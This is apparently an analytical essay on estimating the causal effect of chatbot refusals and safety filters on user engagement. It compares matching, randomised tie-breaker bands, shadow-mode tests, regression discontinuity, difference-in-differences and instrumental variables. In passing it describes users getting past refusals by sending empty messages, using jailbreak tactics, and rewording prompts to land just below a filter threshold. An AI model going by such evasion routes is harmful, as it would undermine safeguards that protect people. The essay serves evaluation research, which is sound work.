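When refusals come from the language model itself, they depend partly on chance, because the model picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. In one log that Kireyev studied, ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo opened with exactly the same request for a story in which a character from *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once.

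Kireyev's method, RAW, treats variation in whether the model refuses the same prompt as a natural experiment, in which chance assigns the treatment without a planned trial. If two users send the same prompt and the model receives no other input, their intentions can't affect which of them it refuses.

Chance variation in refusals is common, at least in small models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times at each of four temperature settings, and sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts got more than one kind of reply, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, the range was 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this remaining variation partly to small rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent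 labelling.

The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies were of the same kind. 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A method that relies on chance will therefore give the most information about requests that a model answers inconsistently, and little about those it nearly always refuses.

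### How the method compares conversations

T = 1 if another language model labelled the first reply as a refusal, and Y = 1 if the user then sent another message, the third in the conversation. The covariates X are a 1,024-number embedding of the prompt and a score from OpenAI's moderation tool for how risky the prompt is. Kireyev kept only prompts that scored above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.

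The study estimates the effect on the refused conversations in four ways:

- **Score matching** pairs refused and answered prompts whose risk scores differ by at most 0.1. In the log for the model Vicuna-13b, it paired a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.
- **Prompt matching** also requires the prompts to be similar, with an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 and scores within 0.01 of each other.
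- **Doubly robust estimation** uses all the conversations, combining a model of who gets refused with a model of who writes again. It supplies the headline results.
- **Trimmed estimation** repeats the doubly robust method without conversations whose estimated chance of refusal is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

All four assume unconfoundedness, so their agreement is no evidence for it.

The data come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demonstration site where users chose a model from a list, and WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Together they cover 15 models. Four of these appear in two separate sets of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and conversation set, or "cells". Thirteen cells passed Kireyev's tests for precision, one of which required at least 500 refused conversations.

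### What happened after a refusal

In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six estimates are compatible with no effect. In the table, "general" means a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic, and "risky" means a sample with extra risky prompts.

| Model and sample | Score matching | Prompt matching | Doubly robust (95% interval) |
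|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b, LMSYS | −4.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −19.2 | −1.6 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −32.8 | −12.8 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −16.0 | −10.6 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −8.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −13.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky | +6.1 | +7.0 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |
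| GPT-4o, risky | −6.4 | −2.1 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky | −14.7 | −30.6 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), risky | −15.3 | −11.9 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024), risky | −18.9 | −3.8 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |

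An operator who stored only a risk score would have reached different conclusions, because matching on that score gave a more negative estimate than the doubly robust method in 11 of the 13 cells. Users can request very different things in prompts with the same score, and those users may differ in how long they usually stay.

For Koala-13b, the raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 with the doubly robust method, but only to 16.0 with score matching and 10.6 with prompt matching. The estimated share of the gap due to confounding therefore depends on the estimator. Prompt matching uses only refused prompts that have a close counterpart, so its estimate may be correct for those prompts but differ from the average over all refusals. Across the 13 cells, the median difference between these two estimators was 1.2 points, but for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 it was 13.2.

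#### What the Γ values cover

Kireyev reports that six of the 13 cells have a Γ above 3, so a hidden confounder would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within matched pairs to overturn the finding. This offers limited reassurance because Γ applies to the matched estimates, not the doubly robust ones. Three of the six cells exceed 3 only with score matching, and two of those, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, have no significant effect in the doubly robust results.

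The score-matched estimate for GPT-4o-mini had a Γ of 4.94, yet it shrank from −13.1 to −1.0 points once the analysis included prompt content. The log apparently already contained a confounder strong enough to explain most of the finding. An analyst with only the risk score could have taken the high Γ as a sign that such a confounder was unlikely.

Four of the seven cells with significant effects also pass the threshold of 3. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has the highest value, 6.34, based on prompt matching.

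#### Repeat users and uncertain labels

In the largest cell, the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Conversations from one person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. Kireyev widened the WildChat intervals to allow for this, but had chosen the 13 cells using the narrower intervals. Each cell's interval had to be no more than 12 points wide, and four of the 13 final intervals exceed that limit. The LMSYS data don't identify users, so the LMSYS intervals can allow only for near-duplicate prompts.

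The estimates also depend on what counts as a refusal. A second labelling model agreed with the first on 89% of replies. When Kireyev used only the second model's labels, the three older GPT-4 versions still showed substantial drops, of 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points. But the estimate for Vicuna-13b fell to −1.8 and was no longer significant. Llama-13b, which had no safety training and showed no effect with the original labels, now showed a small but significant drop of 2.4 points. The findings for the GPT-4 versions are therefore more secure than any claim about which models show no effect.

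#### Almost identical prompts

The most convincing comparisons are between prompts that match almost word for word. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, these pairs give an estimate of −11.7 points, close to the −11.9 for all matched pairs. WildChat used the same temperature in nearly every conversation, so differences in that setting can't explain the result. A gradual change in users or in the service is also unlikely to explain it, because pairs from the same month give −11.6.

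In the three largest WildChat cells, both conversations in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address. Most pairs therefore probably compare one person's conversations on two occasions, which removes differences in occupation, skill or usual intentions. The person's mood or purpose may still have changed, but because the prompts were identical, that change could not have affected the model's response.

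Repeated attempts alone don't give the refused group a larger share of persistent users than the answered group. If a prompt has the same chance of refusal on every attempt, regardless of earlier results, a persistent user adds refused and answered conversations in the same average proportion as anyone else.

But repeated attempts do affect what the outcome measures. Suppose a user gets a refusal, closes the conversation and pastes the same prompt into a new one, where the model answers. The first conversation counts as a user who stopped, even though the user never left the product. Kireyev describes the estimates as negative effects within a conversation, not as lost customers, so an operator can't use them to predict how many users will leave.

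### Persistent users of GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5-turbo has the only large positive estimate, but after allowing for repeat users, its interval is −5.9 to +22.2, which includes zero. If all its conversations were treated as independent, the interval would be +6.0 to +10.3, and an analyst would conclude that refusals encourage people to keep writing.

Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to users who try to get past refusals. But 78% of non-empty messages in this cell retried or escalated the request, the same share as in all 13 cells combined, so that share can't explain why this cell differs from the others.

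Empty messages are a better explanation. In this cell, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal contained no text, compared with at most 5.5% in any other cell. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. The outcome counts each empty message as continued engagement. GPT-3.5's refusals were also short, with a median of 62 characters. The estimate was +14.3 points for shorter refusals and −0.3 for longer ones, although both intervals include zero.

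Kireyev also excluded pairs from the same address, so that each refused user was compared with someone else. The prompt-matched estimate then fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, with an interval of −3.5 to +7.3. Kireyev concludes that the extra messages come from persistence within the same users. The exclusion also made the estimates for the two GPT-4-Turbo versions more negative, from −11.9 to −27.6 and from −3.8 to −10.1. Pairs from different users had less similar prompts, so worse matching may explain some of the fall in all three estimates.

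Hidden intent would bias the comparison in this cell only if it differed between the matched groups and also affected the outcome. The GPT-3.5 log supports the second condition, since people determined to get a particular answer clearly behave differently from people who give up. The evidence for the first is much weaker. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of non-empty messages after a refusal and 4.6% after an answer, but a refusal gives people a reason to try a jailbreak, so the difference could have arisen even if both groups had the same intentions at the start.

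Comparing a person with themselves also holds their stable intentions constant. A positive difference in such pairs is therefore more likely to be a real effect of refusals on persistent people than a bias caused by persistent people being refused more often. The average for another product could have the opposite sign because fewer of its users are persistent.

### Does the method work for a separate filter?

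*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards built into a model from separate automated filters that keep its text from reaching users. RAW is designed for the first kind. A separate classifier with a fixed cutoff would have treated all ten requests for the *Encanto* story alike, leaving nothing to compare. The analyst could still pair similar prompts, but prompts with an embedding similarity of 0.7 may still differ in wording in ways related to what users do next.

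A separate filter's decisions can still be partly random. If the filter checks the model's answer as well as the prompt, it may block one answer and allow another to the same prompt because the model happened to write them differently. An operator can test for this by sending the same prompts through the whole system many times. If the decisions for each prompt never vary, matching has no chance variation to use. If they vary, the analyst must still rule out that account history influences them.

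Estimates become less reliable when refusals are too predictable, as with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of the risky prompts. Its doubly robust estimate was −24.5 points, more negative than the raw gap of about −16, with an interval 23 points wide. There were so few answered prompts to compare that the estimate depended on guesses about how users would have reacted to answers the model almost never gave. Dropping the most predictable cases changed the estimate to −18.0. Kireyev notes that the models an operator most wants to check may be the hardest to measure this way.

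Refusals also change over time. Dai and colleagues tested models every two weeks with Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and found changes that companies had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused much more text related to Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around when Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion drugs. News like this can also change who asks about a subject, which makes before-and-after comparisons risky.

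Kireyev reduced this problem in WildChat by studying one fixed version of a model at a time. Even so, the refusal rate of the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo rose from 8.4% that month to 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date as a covariate changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points in the three largest cells. Kireyev takes this to mean that the prompts and their risk scores already accounted for the change.

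#### What the embedding may miss

Kireyev warns that the embedding may miss features of style that the model reacts to, as well as jailbreak wording. For instance, someone who writes impatiently might be more likely both to be refused and to leave. Kireyev recommends treating results with a Γ below 1.5 as suggestive at best.

The embedding and risk score also predicted refusals well, with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.95 in the nine WildChat cells (0.5 is guessing), so bias amplification is a concern. Roberts and colleagues advise that if some of the wording acts as an instrument, analysts should match on the text only if the confounding this removes is large by comparison. It often seems to be large in Kireyev's data, since including the content of the prompts changed several estimates by 10 points or more. The concern largely disappears for almost identical prompts, because little besides the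 model's random choices determines who gets a refusal.

The people in these logs may also be unusual. Kireyev says both sites attract enthusiasts and testers and warns against applying the figures to consumer products. All the prompts were in English.

### Showing one user two replies

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, keeps intent the same in a different way. A user writes one prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. If one model refuses and the other answers, the same person with the same purpose judges both.

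*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as refusals for lack of access to current prices. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

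The 36% and 8% figures come from different prompts and different people, and Pasch didn't adjust for either difference. Ordinary answers come from all kinds of conversations, while ethical refusals come mainly from those on sensitive subjects. The 4% figure is more informative because both replies went to the same user. But the two models differ in more than their willingness to answer. One may write better, for example, and people may be judging that too.

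A regression estimated that an ethical refusal lowers win rate by 37.5 percentage points, controlling for which models were being compared, the length of the reply and its similarity to the prompt. Refusing usually makes a reply shorter, so controlling for length removes part of the penalty that users impose on refusals. The regression didn't include any measure of what users intended.

Pasch also left out conversations with more than one prompt, about 14% of the total, partly to avoid jailbreak attempts. This makes each vote easier to interpret, but it excludes people who tried again after a refusal, the users who seem to matter most in the GPT-3.5 log. Leaving them out selects users by something they did after the refusal, so the remaining voters may be more or less annoyed by refusals than the full group.

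OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 30% of the prompts that received ethical refusals. Refusals of these prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for refusals of other prompts. Pasch interprets the difference as a sign that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. That may be true, but the other model was probably also more likely to refuse flagged prompts, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer.

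Even a perfect measurement of these votes wouldn't answer RAW's question. Arena users see a refusal beside an alternative that may have done what they asked, while a user with only one reply has to decide whether to rephrase, look elsewhere or give up. An operator can't infer that decision from a strong preference for an answer.

#### Prompts that people decide not to send

Refusals can also affect a log before anyone sends a prompt, because people who expect a model to refuse may ask for something safer or use another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied LMArena data using a discrete-choice model, which infers how much people value different options from the choices they make. In their model, users consider the chance of a refusal as they choose whether to send a safe or risky prompt and then which reply they prefer.

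Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. They estimate that requiring the same moderation rules for every model could increase the proprietary models' market share.

This suggests that refusals hurt an operator in a way that matching refused and answered prompts would miss, because someone who stops sending risky prompts after past refusals appears in neither group. The market shares come from votes on a comparison site, where trying a different model is easy. People who send risky prompts may also prefer open models for other reasons, such as privacy or price, and a choice model can separate those reasons from refusals only if the data or the model's assumptions distinguish them.

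### Censored and uncensored posts on Weibo

The Chinese censorship study by Roberts and colleagues began with 4,685 Weibo users who had each had a post censored in the first half of 2012, and examined what they wrote in the second half. Censors might use information outside the text, so the researchers matched posts on date and each user's past rates of posting and censorship, as well as on topics and wording. The 879 posts in the final sample were more often about environmental protests, and less often about human rights lawyers or central politics, than those in the full sample. The results therefore describe subjects on which censors were inconsistent, much as chance refusals provide evidence mainly about borderline prompts.

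After the matched post, censors removed 0.9% of the censored users' posts with the message "Permission denied", compared with 0.4% of the comparison group's. The censored users did not post less, averaging 600 posts over the next four weeks compared with 588 for the comparison group. Kireyev found a drop for several chatbots, but the outcomes aren't equivalent, because a person can abandon one conversation after a refusal and still use the product just as much that month.

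Hidden intent could also explain the increase in later censorship, as could closer scrutiny by the censors or a turn to more sensitive subjects by the users. Someone planning to join a protest might write a slightly bolder post this week and several much bolder ones next week. If the censors noticed that the first post was bolder and the matching did not account for it, that person would have faced more censorship later even if the first post had stayed up.

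The two groups had almost identical rates of censorship before the matched post, but this can't rule out the third explanation, because the matching used those rates. Similar past rates also wouldn't reveal a plan that a user had only just formed. In the study's sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor that multiplied the odds of censorship by about 1.6 would have been enough to overturn the finding.

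Matching posts more closely on topic left far fewer matches. With two ranges for each topic, 8,283 posts had a match, but with 15 ranges only 50 did. The estimated increase in censorship stayed broadly similar across these versions, which makes it less likely that coarse topic matching produced the result. However, every version used the same summary of the text and the same user histories, so an intention that neither recorded could have affected all the estimates.

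## Which designs avoid the problem?

In most matched comparisons, nobody knows why one case was treated and its match was not. In the Weibo study, for example, nobody knows why the censors removed one post and left its match alone. Other designs use a known reason for the difference in treatment, such as a coin toss, a cutoff or a date. Kireyev's method partly does this, because it relies on chance variation in whether a model refuses the same prompt. Each design replaces unconfoundedness with its own assumption, and most give results for a narrower group than everyone the filter stops.

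### Randomising within safe limits

A provider can't answer dangerous requests at random, but it can randomise borderline ones with a tie-breaker design. It lets through every request with a risk score below some level A, stops every request above a higher level B, and tosses a coin for those in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) studies this design for loyalty schemes and scholarships, where an organisation also wants most of the treatment to go to people at the top of a ranking.

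For Fable 5, the obvious band lies inside the safety margin, which consists of probably benign requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Letting half of these requests through would carry some risk, because the margin also helps contain jailbreaks, but Anthropic considers requests in it very unlikely to be harmful.

Inside the band, the coin toss makes filtering independent of intent, account history and everything else. The analyst only has to assume that the provider followed the toss and that one user's result didn't affect another's. The estimate describes people who send borderline requests, who are also the people a small change in the filter would affect. They are probably more benign than filtered users as a whole.

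Intent can still bias the comparison if each request is randomized separately. Someone who sends the same request five times, with a 50% chance of an answer each time, gets at least one answer 97% of the time, so persistent users end up among those who received an answer. Assigning each user to one group for the whole trial prevents this, except for people with several accounts.

Even a narrow band helps. Let Δ be the share of people whose treatment the coin decides. If the scores are evenly spread, the band is in the middle and the outcome follows a straight line on each side, Owen and Varian show that the design is

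1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as one with a sharp cutoff and no randomisation. Randomising a third of people gives a factor of 1.6, half gives 2.3, and everyone gives 4, which means that a full trial needs only a quarter as many people. Most filters stop far fewer than half of all requests, so the band would be near the top of the ranking. Owen and Varian found that randomising only the second-highest tenth reduced the variance of the most important coefficient to about 60% of its value with a comparable sharp cutoff.

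#### Varying what happens after a flag

An operator can also randomise the filter's response without changing its decisions, for example by choosing at random between a refusal and a fallback on Anthropic's API. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, set the fallback separately for each request, so a customer could also assign it at random.

Such a trial sends no dangerous requests to the stronger model, so it can include everyone the filter stops. With 3,600 filtered users, as in the invented log, and a return rate of about a third, the 95% interval for the difference in return rates between the two responses would extend about 3 percentage points on either side of the estimate. But the trial compares only a refusal with a fallback, so it can't measure the effect of filtering itself. If users return equally often after both, the filter may be driving no users away, or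 it may be driving away the same number with either response.

The wording of a refusal is easier still to randomise, though its effect may depend on how often users see it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies each from an AI system that never refused, refused rarely or refused often. Some refusals came with an explanation. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. A new message that does well in a test on users who seldom meet the filter could therefore do worse with users who meet it many times a day, such as biologists.

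These refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than safety, so the result may not carry over exactly to safety filters. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This is a reason to choose a trial's outcome measure carefully, since the response that satisfies users most could be a worse one.

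### Running the filter without letting it act

The placebo test described earlier needs a period in shadow mode, when the classifier flags requests but doesn't act on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow-mode test of a new Anthropic classifier system on real traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The test was meant to measure how often the system would flag requests, but the same records could help measure its effect on users.

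In shadow mode, the filter flags requests but doesn't block them, so the log records the missing outcome, which is what filtered users would have done if they had gotten their answers. In the invented log, 43.1% of flagged users would return during a shadow period and 33.1% would return once the filter began to act. The difference is the true effect on filtered users, −10 percentage points, and the analyst can calculate it without matching users or knowing their intent.

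This comparison assumes that the classifier flags the same kinds of people in both periods. The flagged group could change if ill-intentioned users leave or learn to disguise their requests once blocking begins. The remaining flagged users would then be more benign and return more often, so the comparison would understate how much the filter discourages users from returning. Randomly assigning users to the two modes over the same period removes this problem, but makes the study a full trial with all the usual risks.

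Shadow mode is easiest to defend before a new classifier launches, while the old safeguards still operate. It adds no risk at that stage, and it shows how people behave when they get an answer that only the new classifier would have blocked.

Only each user's first flag is comparable between shadow mode and active filtering, because an active filter interrupts the conversation after a flag, while in shadow mode it continues and can produce several more. Flags are also rare. At a rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce about 500 flags, so only a large provider could measure a modest effect quickly.

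### Comparing requests on either side of a threshold

A fixed cutoff on the risk score rules out matching on that score, but regression discontinuity makes use of the cutoff. Let S be the score and t the threshold. The effect at the threshold is the jump in the average outcome there:

lim E[Y | S = s] as s falls to t − lim E[Y | S = s] as s rises to t

The design works even if ill-intentioned users are much more common at high scores than at low ones, as long as neither their share nor anything else that affects the outcome, apart from the filter, jumps at t. If t is 0.8, a request that scores 0.801 should come from much the same kind of person as one that scores 0.799.

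In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied this design to Facebook. They ruled out a randomised trial partly because it would leave harmful comments up and malicious users could exploit it. They studied 412 million English comments that 1.3 million adult users in the United States posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. When a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the person who wrote it.

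They took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to those closest to it. The cutoff didn't settle every case, because user reports could remove a comment below it and other systems could spare one above it. They therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion:

effect = (jump in outcome) / (jump in share deleted)

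This gives the effect on comments that Facebook deleted because they crossed the threshold. For users with no recent violation, the estimates were:

| Days after the comment | Change in number of comments and posts (95% interval) | Change in number later hidden or deleted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
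| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to +1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to +6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 interventions in the first week. Deletion therefore reduced commenting by about a third and rule-breaking by about half. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it deterred people from breaking the rules for longer than it deterred them from commenting. The lasting drop in rule-breaking is well supported, but the recovery in commenting is less certain because the interval for the 28-day estimate easily includes a loss as large as the first week's.

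Hiding a comment had no significant effect. Comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, deletion also reduced the number of later comments from other users by an average of 7.4. Treating those users as unaffected would violate the no-interference assumption. This should be less of a problem in private conversations with a chatbot, but it could occur with shared company accounts.

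The estimates apply only at the cutoff. For a chat filter, they would measure how blocking affects people with borderline requests, but not how it affects people whose requests score far above the cutoff. The provider also has to store the scores.

#### When users learn where the threshold is

Suppose 1,000 users fall within a narrow band on each side of the threshold, and 20% of each group are ill-intentioned. As in the invented log, ill intent lowers the return rate by 30 points and the filter lowers it by 10. Comparing the two sides gives the correct effect of −10 points. The design fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they land on.

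Now suppose that half of the 200 ill-intentioned users above the threshold have learned from experience where it is, and reword their requests so that they fall just below it. The lower side then has 1,100 users, 27% of them ill-intentioned, and the upper side has 900, 11% of them ill-intentioned. The estimate becomes −5.2 points because the users the filter stops now seem unusually loyal.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't consider this a credible threat on Facebook, where users couldn't see a comment's score before posting it. It is more credible for a chatbot, because users learn from every block that a prompt was over the threshold and can easily try a reworded one. Some providers also warn users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access only if the requests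 continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Using only each person's first scored request excludes rewording after a block, but it doesn't exclude the effect of what people have learned from other accounts or from each other.

Rewording leaves a trace in the number of requests on each side. The economist Justin McCrary proposed testing whether the density of scores, f(s), is continuous at the threshold. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) states the null hypothesis as

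lim f(s) as s rises to t = lim f(s) as s falls to t

and gives the example of graders who change exam marks. They have a reason to raise a mark just below the pass line but no reason to alter one just above it, so too few marks remain just below. In the invented example, a split of 1,100 to 900 would arise by chance fewer than once in 100,000 samples. On Facebook, the test found no sign of manipulation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for "effects" on what users had done before the comment, and found none that were significant.

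*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review, notes that a continuous density is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity, so passing the density test doesn't prove that a design is sound. *Regression discontinuity design in perinatal epidemiology and birth cohort research* (2022) says the test is informative only when people move across the cutoff in one direction. If 100 curious benign users had reworded their requests to trigger the filter, each side would have had 1,000 users and the test would have found nothing, even though the groups would have differed even more.

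The standard test also needs a continuous score, but a provider may store only whole numbers or a few risk levels. For such scores, *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points to versions of the test that count the cases on either side of the cutoff.

### Changes to the filter on known dates

When a provider tightens or loosens its filter, people who send the same requests get different treatment before and after. A simple before-and-after comparison mixes this with everything else that changed. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the new filter didn't affect:

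effect of the change = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, unaffected group)

Difference-in-differences replaces unconfoundedness with parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount if the filter had stayed the same. One group can have a larger share of ill-intentioned users, as long as that difference stays constant over time.

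Fable 5's filter changed several times in its first three months. Fortune reported the first change on 11 June, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Laurent, 2026) gives the date of the successor model. The other dates come from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology requests blocked |
| By 11 June | Anthropic gives up the silent safeguard on AI development requests |
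| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone after a US export control order |
| 1 July | The model returns with a classifier that flags more benign coding requests |
| 8 July | Subscribers need usage credits, after a week in which their plans included some use |
| 7 August | A narrower biology classifier takes over |
| 1 September | Anthropic introduces Fable 5.1 |

Comparing how often programmers came back before and after the July redeployment would not isolate the effect of the new classifier. Anthropic had trained it to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The period before the change lasted only three days, and its users were launch-week enthusiasts. Nobody could use the model for the next 19 days, and some of those users had presumably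 moved to other products. The price also changed a week after the model returned. The classifier, the unusual early users, the outage or the price could each explain a difference in return rates.

The August change, which cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%, allows a much better design. Anthropic kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the update mainly affected people with everyday questions. The price change and the arrival of Fable 5.1 limit the study period to 30 days before the update and 25 days after it.

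Suppose the filter stopped 40% of people with everyday biology questions in July. An 85% cut would bring this down to 6%. Suppose also that this group's return rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, while the rate for people with history questions rose by 1 point. The difference is 3.4 points. Dividing it by the 34-point fall in the share stopped gives an estimate that being stopped lowers a person's chance of returning by 10 points.

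This design would give a wrong estimate if the mix of people asking biology questions changed. News of the update might bring back doctors who had given up on Fable 5. If these doctors made up 10% of the biology users in August and returned 20 points more often than the rest, the group's return rate would rise by a further 2 points, and the estimated effect would be −15.9 instead of −10. People with harmful plans might also come to test the new boundary, which would move the estimate in the opposite direction. Neither change would show up in the history group.

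One remedy is to choose people by what they asked in July and follow them into August, so that newcomers can't affect the result. However, the estimate then describes only people who were still using the service in July, and those who minded the blocks most may already have left.

The treatment may also have changed. Anthropic announced in June that blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8, and in August that they would go to Opus 5. An analyst has to check which model answered on each date, since a better substitute could make a block less harmful to users even if the classifier stayed the same.

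### Instruments

An earlier example treated the two rows of the invented log as a lenient and a strict version of the classifier, each handling 5,000 users. The version a user got is an instrument, and matching on it amplifies the bias from hidden intent. The right way to use it is to compare everyone who got one version with everyone who got the other.

With the return rates for ordinary topics applied to both rows, the totals are:

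| Classifier version | Share filtered | Share of all users who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 11% | 62.9% |
| Strict | 61% | 57.9% |

The strict version stopped 50 points more users and lowered the return rate by 5 points, so the estimated effect is

(57.9 − 62.9) / (0.61 − 0.11) = −10 points

which is correct. Matching on the version gives −17.4. The instrument's estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points compared with ±2.5, but its interval is centred on the right answer.

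Randomly assigning users to a strict or lenient version of the filter makes the instrument independent of intent. The version must also affect the outcome only by changing who is filtered (the exclusion restriction), which would fail if the strict classifier also made replies slower. Finally, the strict version must stop everyone the lenient one would have stopped. Retraining can easily break this last condition, because a new classifier may allow some requests that the old one stopped, even as it catches new ones.

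The estimate applies to users whom only the strict version would stop. In the example, 20% of them are ill-intentioned, compared with 33% of all filtered users. If a block lowered the return rate by 15 points for benign users and had no effect on ill-intentioned ones, the estimate would be −12 points, while the average effect on all filtered users would be −10.

A provider updating a classifier often has two versions ready. If it considers both safe enough to use, it can split users between them for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

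#### Complaints written with AI

A study outside AI safety shows what an instrument can add to a rich set of recorded covariates. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026, Nature Human Behaviour) examined whether people who use a language model to write a complaint are more likely to get relief from a bank or other financial firm. After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of complaints that a detection tool classed as probably AI-written led to some form of relief, compared with 39.9% of those it classed as human-written, a gap of 9.4 percentage points.

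Because people who use AI may differ from those who don't, the study used the share of households with Internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home as instruments. Both were measured by zip code before ChatGPT existed, and both predicted AI use.

The method's first stage predicts AI use from the instruments and recorded covariates. The residual is the part of each person's choice that this prediction misses. The second stage adds the residual to AI use and the covariates as predictors of relief. If the residual helps predict relief, something unrecorded affects both AI use and relief.

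Shin and colleagues estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.9 to 8.9. The residual had a negative coefficient, which implies that people with an unrecorded tendency to use AI would have done worse than others if nobody had used it. The model already included the month, state, product, type of issue, local income and education, and an embedding of the complaint's text. An analyst who matched on all of these would still have missed this difference between people and probably underestimated the benefit of AI use.

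The study tested the exclusion restriction by checking whether the instruments predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, and neither did so significantly. This is the right test, but it was too weak to establish whether the restriction holds. At the highest rate of AI use in the data, 9.8%, moving from no Internet access to universal access would raise the log-odds of relief through AI use by only about 0.03. The interval in the earlier data runs from −0.25 to +0.13, so the test could have missed a direct effect several times as large.

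The same arithmetic suggests that zip codes alone would have given an interval tens of points wide, so much of the precision must come from the assumed form of the two models. The evidence for hidden selection also depends on that form.

Shin and colleagues also ran three randomised experiments with 1,010 participants, who were more willing to offer compensation when ChatGPT had edited a complaint. The experiments support the claim that AI editing helps, but not the estimate of how much it helps in real complaints or the claim about who uses AI. They also address the possibility that AI led new kinds of people to complain, which the instruments couldn't. Loosening a safety filter can similarly change who asks.

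### Measuring intent indirectly

The remaining approach is to record something related to intent. An operator could ask people what they plan to use the product for, but it has to ask before the filter acts, such as at sign-up. Few people would admit to planning a crime, but the answers could still distinguish between students, penetration testers and people who state no purpose.

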